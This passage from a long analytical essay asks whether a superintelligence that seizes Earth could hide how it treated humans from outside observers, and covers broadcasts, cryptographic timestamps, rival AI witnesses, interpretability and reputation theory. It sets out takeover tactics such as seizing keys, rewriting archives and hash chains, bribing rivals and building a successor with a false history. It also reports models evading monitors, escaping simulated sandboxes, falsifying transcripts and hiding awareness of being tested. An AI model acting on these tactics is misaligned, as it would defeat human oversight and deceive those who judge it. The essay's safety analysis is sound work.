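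Supporters of the plan reply to many of these objections that it can work even if no alien receives the broadcast. Someone threatened at home might shout through an open window without knowing whether a policeman is outside, because the attacker doesn't know either. But a superintelligence can calculate how far the signal carries, and would give no weight to a broadcast that nobody could have picked up.

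### How much one transmitter could send

One skeptical commenter asked for a rough calculation of what a receiver in Andromeda would need, and did not get one. Such a calculation is not difficult. The number of bits per second that a receiver can pick up is roughly

R = PGA / (4πd² × 2kT)

where P is the transmitter's power, G is how strongly its dish concentrates that power in one direction, A is the effective area of the receiver, d is the distance, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the noise of the receiver expressed as a temperature. The 2 allows for imperfect equipment, since each bit has to arrive with somewhat more energy than the theoretical minimum.

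Take a 70-meter dish that transmits half a megawatt at a wavelength of 3.5 centimeters, about as strong as NASA's planetary radar at Goldstone in California. That makes G about 26 million. Suppose the aliens have the same 197 radio dishes that Sheikh and colleagues assumed for detecting Earth, with an effective area of 23,000 square meters and a noise temperature of 25 kelvin. Suppose also that they have pointed all of them at the Sun and are listening on the right frequency. At Proxima Centauri, 4.24 light-years away, they could receive about 20,000 bits per second. (The transmitter would have to be in the southern hemisphere, because Proxima never rises at Goldstone.)

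The rate falls with the square of the distance. The table shows how long it takes to send either a day's news for the lunar recorder or the smallest useful archive, using Turchin and Denkenberger's size for each.

| Distance | Bits per second | 100-kilobyte news bulletin | 100-gigabyte archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri | 20,000 | 40 seconds | 15 months |
| 100 light-years | 36 | 6 hours | 700 years |
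| 1,000 light-years | 0.36 | 26 days | 70,000 years |
| Andromeda | 0.00000006 | 440,000 years | 440 billion years |

A receiver like ours in Andromeda would therefore get nothing. To pick up one bit per second, the aliens would need dishes with a combined area of about 570,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of France. At that rate, a page of text would take about four and a half hours. The dishes would still be far smaller than the solar-system-sized antenna the commenter had wondered about. The beam would be more than a thousand light-years across by the time it arrived, wide enough to cover many stars. But somebody there would have to build the receiver, point it at our galaxy and be listening during the right few hours, 2.5 million years from now.

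Nearby stars are a better target for anyone who wants to leave a record. A dish could send a short warning to each of several hundred stars within 100 light-years, or a full daily bulletin to one of them. A daily bulletin would be a more useful baseline than any buried archive, because it would continue until the takeover and the superintelligence could not retrieve the bulletins already sent. If the nearest stars have no inhabitants, the bulletins would continue past them, growing fainter, and could still reach anyone farther out with a larger receiver.

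The agent's best response would be to take over the dish and keep publishing bulletins in the same style, with the same sort of news about the same people. The receivers would then see no break, and they would need some other way to tell which bulletins humans had written.

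## Timestamps, signatures and other cryptographic proof

Humans could sign their bulletins so that receivers could tell them from the agent's imitations. Cryptographic tools can show who sent a message, whether anyone has changed it, and roughly when it was written. Most of these tools depend on hash functions.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of bits called the file's hash. One standard function, SHA-256, always produces 256 bits. Its hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal, and its hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A computer can calculate a hash almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way to find a file that produces a given hash, or to find two files with the same hash. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible files than hashes. Someone who has kept only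 the hash of an archive can therefore detect a change to a single comma by hashing the archive again.

To make digital signatures, a signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check her signatures. Leslie Lamport showed in the 1970s that a hash function is enough to build such a scheme. The signer picks 256 pairs of random numbers as her private key and publishes the hashes of all 512 numbers as her public key. To sign a message, she hashes it and goes through the 256 bits of the result, revealing the first number of a pair for a 0 and the second for a 1. Anyone can hash the revealed numbers and compare them with her published list. A forger who wants to sign a different message needs numbers she has not revealed, and would have to run the hash function backward to get them. The signer needs a new set of numbers for each message, because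 signing reveals half of them.

Common signature schemes depend on other mathematics. An RSA public key, for example, contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find those primes can sign as the owner.

In a hash chain, each entry in a log includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. Anyone who knows the latest hash can therefore check the whole log for alterations.

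### Haber and Stornetta's timestamps

Anyone can change the date on a computer file, and as the textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* points out, the file will show no sign of tampering. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to time-stamp a digital document*, proposed a way to date the data itself. It works like this:

1. Alice hashes her document and sends the hash to a timestamping service, which never sees the document.
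2. The service makes a certificate containing a serial number, the time, Alice's name and hash, and a link to the previous customer's request. The link includes a hash of the link before it, so the certificates form a chain. The service signs the certificate and sends it to Alice.
3. When the next customer, Bob, sends a request, the service tells Alice who he is.
4. If somebody later doubts Alice's date, they check the signature and ask Bob for his certificate, which should contain Alice's hash. They can continue along the chain in either direction for as long as they like.

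Haber and Stornetta proposed two schemes to stop anyone from faking a document's date, even with the timestamping service's help. In one, the service links each customer's certificate to the next, so to back-date a document it would have to insert a certificate between two that are already linked. The other scheme has no central service. It uses the document's hash to choose other users, more or less at random, who must sign and date the document.

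A dishonest service with enough accomplices could still invent a whole chain of customers. Services can prevent this by regularly publishing their latest hash where many people will see it, because an invented chain would then have to lead to a hash already in print. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and prints its hash in *The New York Times*.

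A follow-up paper, *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992), explains how to establish the earliest and latest times a document could have been made. The writer can show that it was made after a certain time by including something nobody could have predicted before then, as kidnappers do when they photograph a hostage with that day's newspaper. The writer can show that it was made before a certain time by using it to cause an event that others can observe, such as the printing of its hash.

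### What the proof leaves out

A valid timestamp shows that certain data existed by a certain time. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed the data. Neither shows that the data are true or complete. An AI planning a takeover could write ten histories of the coming year, timestamp them all, and later show visitors only the one that fits best, which would still carry a genuine date.

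A missing timestamp doesn't prove much either. The postcard that Soviet officers planted at Katyn had no timestamp, but neither did any genuine postcard from 1941. A document without a timestamp would be suspicious only if people at the time had timestamped nearly everything.

A signature also doesn't show when it was made. A thief who steals a key in 2030 can sign a letter and date it 2026. If the owner had timestamped her genuine signatures when she made them, an observer could still trust them, because the timestamps would show that the signatures existed before the theft.

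### After a takeover

An agent that takes over Earth can seize private keys by hacking computers, threatening the keyholders or reading passwords out of scanned brains. It could then keep sending signed bulletins to other stars. The keyholders could prevent this by destroying the keys at the first sign of trouble, but only if they notice the takeover in time. A capable agent would probably take the keys before doing anything noticeable.

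According to *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, the security of Haber and Stornetta's timestamping scheme rests on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values being reliably available. Printing those values in thousands of newspapers makes them available enough to stop any human forger. But an agent that controls every library could reprint the newspapers with a different hash and build a new chain of hashes that leads to it. A visitor with only the agent's copies would find that everything matched.

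Bitcoin, whose founding paper cites Haber and Stornetta, protects its chain by requiring a lot of computation to build it. Computers called miners collect recent transactions into a block, add the hash of the previous block, and try one number after another until the new block's hash begins with enough zeros. This is called proof of work. Users accept the valid chain that took the most work, so anyone rewriting an old block has to redo the work for that block and every later one.

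This protects the chain only from people with less energy than the miners. Recent estimates put Bitcoin's electricity use at around 150 terawatt-hours a year. If it had used that much in each of its 18 years, which overstates the early ones, the total would be 2,700 terawatt-hours, or about 10¹⁹ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so it emits that much energy in

10¹⁹ ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁶) ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ seconds

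or 26 billionths of a second. An agent that captured only a billionth of the Sun's light could rebuild the chain with 26 seconds' worth of energy, and less if its machines were more efficient than today's. The new chain could contain any dates the agent liked. An observer who had a single block hash from the original would notice the difference, but that hash would expose the forgery without any proof of work.

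Sheer energy is much less help against a good hash. To replace an archive without changing its 256-bit hash, a forger who can only guess needs about 2²⁵⁶ tries. If each try used only the Landauer minimum energy for erasing one bit at 3 kelvin, all the energy the Sun emits in ten billion years would power about 2²²¹ tries, so the forger would need nearly 30 billion Suns. A quantum computer could search in about 2¹²⁸ steps. That is a good reason to use a 512-bit hash, which takes up only 32 more bytes. The forger would do better to look for a mathematical flaw in the hash, and AI systems have recently found several flaws in other parts of cryptography.

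### What AI broke in 2026

In September 2026 Eric Lu used an AI coding agent to factor an 862-bit challenge number. *New RSA number factored* estimates that an RSA key of that size is about as strong as a 74-bit secret key. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher then factored an 896-bit number. According to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026), that calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, equivalent to about 1,100 graphics processors running the whole time. Claude had adapted existing software to run on graphics processors, so the record came from better engineering, not a new factoring method. Ordinary computers still cannot factor the 2,048-bit keys now in common use.

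Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the agents, working with human cryptographers, found new methods that make it easier to forge signatures under old 1,024-bit keys and to factor the keys themselves. Larger keys remain secure. A letter signed with a 1,024-bit key twenty years ago is therefore becoming weaker evidence of who wrote it, unless a timestamp shows that the signature is old. These results don't affect hash functions or post-quantum signatures (schemes designed to resist quantum computers), because neither depends on factoring being hard.

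In October, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is more relevant to hashes. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of short logical conditions can all be true at once. It held that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

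2^O(n log log n / √log n)

which grows more slowly than any exponential, though only slightly. They show that many results that relied on the old hypothesis survive, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker one from 1990 that the new algorithms do not contradict.

Running a hash function backward is itself a 3-SAT problem. You write every step of the calculation as logical conditions, fix the output, and look for an input that satisfies them all. For SHA-256 this takes perhaps a few hundred thousand conditions. But Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculates that even an improved version of the algorithm starts to beat older methods only at about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. The refutation therefore doesn't weaken SHA-256 in practice.

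*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the refutation also doesn't settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Checking whether a forged signature passes is quick, so a practical method for solving all such problems would break every scheme described here. Nobody has proved that hash functions are one-way, and such a proof would show that P and NP differ.

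The elliptic-curve signatures used by Bitcoin and many websites look less secure. kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes an attack on these curves that researchers in Bochum developed from the October refutation, but nobody has worked out how much computation it would need against the common 256-bit curves. On December 2 three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies said that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

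The National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive government systems to switch to post-quantum methods at once. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the advisory's wording that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the agency's older guidance already excluded those curves. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, experts told Geller (2026) that there is no evidence AI has cracked modern encryption. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the advice, since the replacements are all relatively new.

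One of those replacements is ML-DSA, a standard signature scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by outside cryptographers, estimates that using the attack on even the smallest version of ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack has an advantage only on lattices of a much larger degree than the standards use. Gao, Han and Hu (2026), in *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, found faster attacks for ordinary computers on versions of ML-DSA scaled up without limit, but they do not claim to weaken the version people use.

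In July, a Claude model took about 60 hours to find a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a signature scheme that had been through two years of expert review as a candidate for standardization. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, writes that this cut the work of recovering a key from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸ in the smallest test version, and that the designers withdrew the scheme. For the next size up, The Hacker News (2026) reports a drop from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still too many to carry out.

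Signatures that rely only on hash functions look like the safest choice for a record that must withstand a superintelligence, because they don't depend on factoring, elliptic curves or lattices. In 2024, standards bodies approved one called SLH-DSA, a distant descendant of Lamport's scheme. But hash functions have failed before. Haber and Stornetta cited MD4 when it was new, and within about five years a cryptographer had found two files with the same MD4 hash. Anthropic also reported an AI attack on a reduced version of AES, a cipher that doesn't rely on number theory but scrambles data in repeated rounds, much as hash functions do.

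The usual precaution is to timestamp an archive again with a newer hash function before the old one fails. After a takeover, only the agent could do this, so humans could instead publish two hashes of each archive beforehand, made with functions of very different design. A forger would then have to find one fake that matched both.

### A hash beyond the agent's reach

Humans could broadcast the hash of an archive to other stars before any AI is able to take over. The agent can replace an anchor anywhere on Earth, but not one already traveling away at the speed of light. With the Goldstone-sized dish and the receiver assumed earlier, 512 bits take about 14 seconds to transmit to a star 100 light-years away. The full 100-gigabyte archive would take 700 years.

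The broadcast needs no timestamping service. Aliens 100 light-years away would know that the hash left Earth at least 100 years before the day they recorded it. If the agent later broadcasts the hash of a doctored archive, that hash will arrive later. The message would also have to explain which hash function to use, since 512 random-looking bits would mean nothing on their own. A few thousand bytes might be enough for the explanation, if aliens could understand it, and would take about a quarter of an hour to send.

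One hash can cover an archive of any size. The archivists hash every file, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat until a single hash is left. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta used trees like this so that one published hash could be used to verify many documents. A billion files take 30 rounds. To check one file against the final hash, an observer needs that file and 30 other hashes, one from each round, which total 1,920 bytes.

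Such a tree would make scattered archives much more useful. An observer who finds a metal disc drifting through the solar system has to worry that the agent planted it. If the disc carries a few files, each with its 30 hashes, and these combine to give the hash that arrived from Earth long before, the observer can be confident that the files were in the original archive, even if the rest of it is lost.

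An AI that helped compile the archive and knew a flaw in the hash function could prepare two versions of a file with the same hash, submit one, and swap in the other after the takeover. Creating such a pair is much easier than matching the hash of an existing file. For a 256-bit hash, it takes about 2¹²⁸ tries by brute force instead of 2²⁵⁶. Humans could make this harder by adding their own random data to each file before hashing it.

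The archive itself still has to survive, because a hash is far too short to reconstruct it from. If the agent destroys every copy, the receiver has a 512-bit hash and nothing to compare it with.

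## Rival AIs as witnesses and inspectors

A hash is useful only if somebody has kept the archive it came from, and a rival AI might have kept it. The rival might also have watched the takeover. It could have had cameras in the same streets and talked to the same people, while an observer at another star has to work from faint, old light.

### What makes a rival a good witness

After Aktion 1005 and Katyn, much of the truth came from evidence held by enemies whom the culprits could not reach. An agent that rules Earth alone has no such enemies, but one that shares Earth with rival AIs does. Their evidence is independent of the agent's if four conditions hold:

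- The rivals have their own sensors. A rival that sees humans only through the agent's cameras will archive a second copy of whatever the agent chose to show.
- They have their own storage, which the agent cannot edit.
- They do not collude with the agent.
- At least one of them survives, with its files, until the observer arrives.

A rival with opposed interests is less likely to collude, but it also has a reason to lie. Suppose half of all rivals would tell the truth about a kind agent, and the other half would falsely accuse it to get it punished. Suppose also that an unkind agent could bribe only 5% of rivals to clear it. A favorable report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.05, or 10, and raises an observer's belief in kindness from 50% to 91%. An accusation has a ratio of 0.5/0.95 and lowers that belief only to 34%. An observer should therefore take a rival's praise seriously but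 ask for physical evidence of its accusations.

The agent should give its rivals no more for their silence than it expects to lose from exposure. With the 1% risk of total ruin assumed earlier, that is 1% of its future. If each rival wants a thousandth of the agent's future to keep quiet, the agent breaks even at ten rivals and should not try to bribe more. Ten is probably too many in practice, because one refusal makes all the other bribes worthless, so the last rival to agree can demand much more. The agent would also have to keep bribing its rivals until the observers came, possibly for hundreds of millions of years, since a rival could take a bribe and sell the evidence later.

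### When one AI wins or the rivals share the guilt

There may be no rival AIs to act as witnesses or inspectors. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it a hard question whether several superintelligences of similar ability will ever coexist. One AI might make a breakthrough and dominate the rest. Several might fuse their minds, or build a single successor to represent their combined goals.

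Each of these outcomes leaves one AI in control of all the archives. A winner can edit the loser's files as easily as its own. A merger is no better for the observer, because the merged AI has one reputation to protect and holds every file that could damage it.

A losing AI could still broadcast what it knew. With the transmitter and receiver assumed earlier, transmitting a thousand-word account to a star 100 light-years away would take about 22 minutes, and the winner could never retrieve it. But the account would come from an enemy of the winner, so the recipients should treat it as an accusation. It would be more convincing if it contained details they could check, such as the hour when Earth's phone network went silent.

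Rivals may also not want to expose the agent, because they took part in what it did. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs could respect one another's property while dividing up everything that humans own. Someone who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen doesn't conclude that the farmer is a thief, and an AI might likewise see how its partner treats humans and still trust it.

The blogger guive argues in *The case for AI property rights* that a coalition of AIs that violently dispossessed humans would undermine confidence in property generally, because each member would wonder whether it was next. He compares humans to Alaska. The other 49 states could seize Alaska's wealth, roughly $1 trillion, by amending the Constitution and winning the resulting civil war. They refrain, he thinks, partly because seizing it would make every other owner feel less safe.

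This argument is reasonable for AIs that have to guess at one another's intentions. But if they can inspect one another's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, they can check that their partners intend to rob only humans. The fear would also have to stop the coalition before it acted, because afterward every member has something to hide, and ten matching accounts from guilty AIs are little better evidence than one. An observer could try to split the group by offering leniency to the first member to confess, as competition authorities do with cartels. That might work if some members were much guiltier than others.

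### Reading the agent instead of its record

An observer who could read the agent's mind might not need witnesses. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs could establish trust directly by inspecting each other's minds. If those minds were too hard to read, the AIs could redesign themselves to be legible, or they could jointly supervise the construction of a third AI that both trusted to represent them. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, from the same supplement, adds that they could hand power to the third AI a little at a time, to limit what either would lose if something went wrong.

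The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates the value of inspection. Two suspects get two years each in prison if both keep quiet and three years each if both inform. If only one informs, the informer gets one year and the other gets four. Whatever the other does, each suspect gets a shorter sentence by informing, so standard game theory predicts that both will inform, even though both would serve less time if both kept quiet.

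Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, studied versions of the game in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program called FairBot cooperates (keeps quiet) if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic by which a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Let S be "both FairBots cooperate". If S is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates and will cooperate too, so S is true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S, and both programs cooperate. This works even if the two programs are written in different programming languages.

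Yudkowsky and Soares use proofs as a stand-in for careful reasoning in general, and don't expect real AIs to run on them. They conclude from the result that a promise can bind if the other party can tell those who keep promises from those who break them. They compare humans to a used-car buyer who knows nothing about cars. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000, so buying makes sense only if more than 80% of the cars on offer work. Dealers who can tell that the buyer is ignorant will offer broken cars.

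Ford makes the stronger assumption that mature civilizations can read any mind. They would then be able to read an agent's mind without needing the agent to redesign itself or help build anything.

If any of this is feasible, it weakens the reputation argument, which holds that sparing humanity would show strangers that the agent can be trusted. Strangers who can inspect the agent directly may not care how it treated humans.

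### The risks of opening up

One advocate of the reputation argument replies that an AI would be foolish to let a stranger inspect it. Inspection would reveal its abilities, its goals and any structure an enemy could exploit. The results might also be unreliable, because the inspected AI could be more advanced than the inspector and might show a trustworthy interior while hiding its real objectives. The advocate concludes that living, flourishing creators are a better signal, because an AI can show them without exposing itself, and they would be difficult to fake without actually spending resources on their care.

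The first half of this argument is persuasive, but the conclusion is weaker. An observer who fears that the interior is faked should also fear that the planet is faked. Care that requires so little of the agent also proves little about its character.

An agent might also reduce the exposure by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. It might prove something about its own program this way, but it would have to find something worth proving. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no known theorem is both provable about an AI in an unknown environment and strong enough to mean that the AI will turn out well.

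Building an AI jointly lets both parents keep their own minds closed, but it requires them to be near-equals. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude humans from such projects because humans could not tell a sound design from a fraudulent one, and an AI from Earth might have the same problem when working with an alien a hundred million years older.

### Thompson's compiler

Inspectors also have to trust their tools. The classic demonstration is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system. Thompson described a corrupted version of a compiler, the program that turns human-readable source code into the executable code a computer runs.

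Thompson's compiler recognized the program that checks passwords when users log in, and added a password of his own to it. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he made a second change, which recognized the source code of the compiler itself and inserted both changes whenever somebody compiled it. After compiling this version once, he could remove both changes from the source, and the executable compiler would still put them into every new version of itself. He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from code they cannot trust, and that tampering in lower layers, such as processor microcode, would be even harder to find.

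An alien that inspected the judged agent with the agent's own tools could not trust the results, just as a programmer could not trust Thompson's compiler. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that humans could not tell whether lie-detection methods supplied by an AI were genuine. The same problem arises when two AIs build a third together, because one of them probably built the factory they use.

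*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) offers a partial solution to Thompson's problem, using a second compiler from an independent source. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler was supposedly made by compiling its own source code with itself. The tester compiles that source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is uncorrupted, this final version should match it bit for bit. A corrupted compiler would pass only if the second compiler were corrupted to match. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one.

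The method relies on independent custodians, as do most defenses that work against forgery. Aliens would be well placed to use the same idea, since the agent cannot have tampered with instruments made at another star. They would still have to extract the agent's mind from its hardware, preferably by reading the hardware directly instead of relying on a copy it produces, and confirm that this mind was the one in control and not a decoy kept for inspectors.

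A match also shows only that the executable corresponds to its source. Today's AI systems have no source code that would reveal their motives. Training produces billions of numbers, and an inspector could be certain the numbers were the right ones without knowing how the system would behave.

### How far people can read AI systems

Humans mostly monitor AI systems by having another AI check their actions and the reasoning they write down before acting. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls a system monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it misbehaving. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (December 2, 2026), reports that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

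The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes. It also reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, got out unnoticed in 45% of its attempts in the most weakly protected of several simulated environments, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The monitor saw only actions, and the 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of its total. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model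 lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that written reasoning will reveal less as models become more intelligent.

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one module to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from that description. A more accurate reconstruction indicates that the description contains more information about the activation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Investigators who used the method were also better at working out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

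This is real but limited progress toward reading an artificial mind. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, so the team confirmed its findings by other methods. Both modules also start out as copies of the model they are meant to explain. That seems harmless with today's models, but copies of a superintelligence could help hide what it was hiding, much as Thompson's compiler passed its hidden backdoor on to new versions of itself.

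Researchers are still a long way from completely understanding AI internals. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) call methods that read internals promising but not yet mature enough to replace the oversight methods that are weakening. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that its team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical goals, and a year later Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. None of this limits what an alien with a hundred million years of practice could do, but it gives little support to Ford's assumption that every mind becomes readable.

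### Present motives and past conduct

Even a perfect reading of the agent's motives would show what it wants now, not what it did to its creators. If it still has its memories, an inspector might read those too and compare them with the physical evidence. But the agent could have deleted them. It could also have built a successor with decent motives and a false history, handed everything over to it and switched itself off. The inspector would then be examining a successor that sincerely believed its predecessor had treated humans well.

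Human investigators have already had trouble reconstructing what AI agents did. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI trying to work out what had happened, mainly from about 1,300 transcripts written by the agents themselves. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed others that were harder to detect. It also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers.

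Lindsey notes that investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Researchers can usually find out only by rerunning the same model on the same text and examining its activations, so they need the model and an accurate transcript.

An observer who can read an agent's present motives may still need this history, depending on what the observer wants. A trader would have no practical use for the agent's past if it could be certain of the agent's future conduct, but present motives don't guarantee future ones. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a young AI may sincerely promise something that the superintelligence it becomes will disregard, much as adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four. An agent that looked after its creators while its power grew a millionfold has shown that its conduct lasted through that growth, which a single inspection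 could not show.

An observer who wants to deter cruelty needs to know an agent's history, even if it can read the agent's present motives perfectly. If the observer forgave every agent whose present motives were good, an agent could kill its creators, build a trustworthy successor and escape punishment. The successor could be unkind and keep most of the original agent's goals, as long as it reliably honored its deals with anyone powerful enough to inspect it.

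Observers could close this loophole by holding whoever has the gains responsible, as courts sometimes do when one company takes over another. A successor that inherited Earth would then owe restitution for how its predecessor got it, even if the successor did nothing wrong itself. But the observers would have to know what the predecessor had done.

A rival could help by keeping a copy of the agent's mind from soon after the takeover. The copy would still have the memories that the agent later deleted, and an observer could examine it without the agent's consent. A copy would be hard to get because few things would be better guarded. If the two AIs later made peace, the agent would probably insist that the rival delete it.

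## Reputation when the judged agent can delete its record

If the agent's rivals delete what they know, strangers will have to judge the agent mostly by the evidence it leaves for them. Economists have studied a smaller version of this problem, in which sellers delete their bad reviews. Their results are easier to follow after a simpler model in which everyone knows what everyone else has done.

### A chain of civilizations

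Suppose civilization B discovers a weaker civilization A. If B shares the resources, each gets a payoff of 2. If B takes what it wants, B gets 3 and A gets 0. A can't retaliate, so B seems to do best by taking. But then a stronger civilization C discovers B and faces the same choice, D discovers C, and so on without end. Every civilization after A is the stronger party once and the weaker party once.

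A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. In one equilibrium of this chain, everybody takes. Each civilization gets 3 as the stronger party and 0 as the weaker one, and sharing would only reduce the 3 to 2. In another, each civilization shares with those that shared with somebody weaker, and takes from those that did not. (A, which had nobody weaker to share with, is treated as if it had shared.) Each civilization then gets 2 in each role, or 4 in total, while one that took would get 3.

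The kind equilibrium works only if each newcomer knows how the last civilization behaved. Suppose a civilization has a chance m of meeting a stronger one, which has a chance d of finding out that it took. Sharing gives it 2 + 2m on average and taking gives it 3 + 2m(1 − d), so it does better to share only if

m × d > 1/2

If newcomers never find out, d is zero and nobody has a reason to share. The threshold is high here because taking raises the stronger party's payoff by half. It takes far less to deter a superintelligence that would gain only a millionth of its future by mistreating humans, as the earlier calculations showed.

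Newcomers also need to know why one agent took from another. Suppose B took from A, and C, who now discovers B, is supposed to punish B by taking from it. If D will judge C only by whether it took, C gains 1 by punishing B and later loses 2, so it does better to let B off. B can foresee this and take from A without expecting punishment. The threat of punishment is credible only if D can tell that C was punishing a thief, so D has to know what B did to A. In a longer chain, D may also have to know whether B was itself punishing A. One false entry far back in the record could make a theft look like a punishment.

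A superintelligence might not need a false entry to justify taking from humans. Humans are the civilization it discovered, and they kill billions of chickens and other weaker animals every year. An observer that applied the rule strictly and counted these animals as agents might decide that the superintelligence was entitled to take from humans.

Both equilibria are stable, so we can't tell from the chain which one to expect. Some advocates of the reputation argument think reputation would gradually move everyone toward the kind equilibrium. The standard theory of reputation partly supports them, but it assumes a complete record.

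### Reputation with a full record

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player who faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays only once but observes all previous play. For example, in each round a seller supplies either good or bad products, and a new customer, who can't tell which, buys either a lot or a little. The table gives the seller's payoff first and the customer's second.

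| | Customer buys a lot | Customer buys a little |
|---|---|---|
| Seller supplies good products | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| Seller supplies bad products | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Supplying bad products earns the seller 0.5 more than supplying good ones, whatever the customer does. The customer wants to buy a lot only if good products are more likely than bad ones. In a single sale, the seller therefore supplies bad products, the customer buys a little, and both get 0. This is the seller's minmax payoff, the lowest payoff customers can hold it to while acting in their own interests. If the seller could commit to supplying good products, customers would buy a lot and the seller would get 1, its commitment payoff.

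A player is patient if it values a payoff in the next round almost as much as one now. Suppose the seller's discount factor δ is 0.999, meaning that each round counts 99.9% as much as the one before. Its payoff from the whole game is then the average of its payoffs in all rounds, weighted in this way.

Patience makes good behavior possible but doesn't guarantee it. When everybody knows the seller cares only about its own payoff, a patient seller can end up with any of a range of payoffs above the minmax, according to Manea's lecture slides *Reputation* (2016). The kind and selfish chains of civilizations could likewise both last.

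Fudenberg and Levine showed that a little uncertainty about the seller removes the bad outcomes. Suppose customers think there is a 1% chance the seller is an honest type, which always supplies good products. An opportunistic seller, which cares only about its payoff, can imitate the honest type. Whenever customers think good products are no more likely than bad ones, and good products then arrive, the probability that the seller is honest at least doubles. Six such surprises raise it from 1% to at least 64%, and from then on customers buy a lot. The seller loses at most 1.5 in each of those six rounds, compared with its commitment payoff, so in every equilibrium its average for the whole game is at least 0.99.

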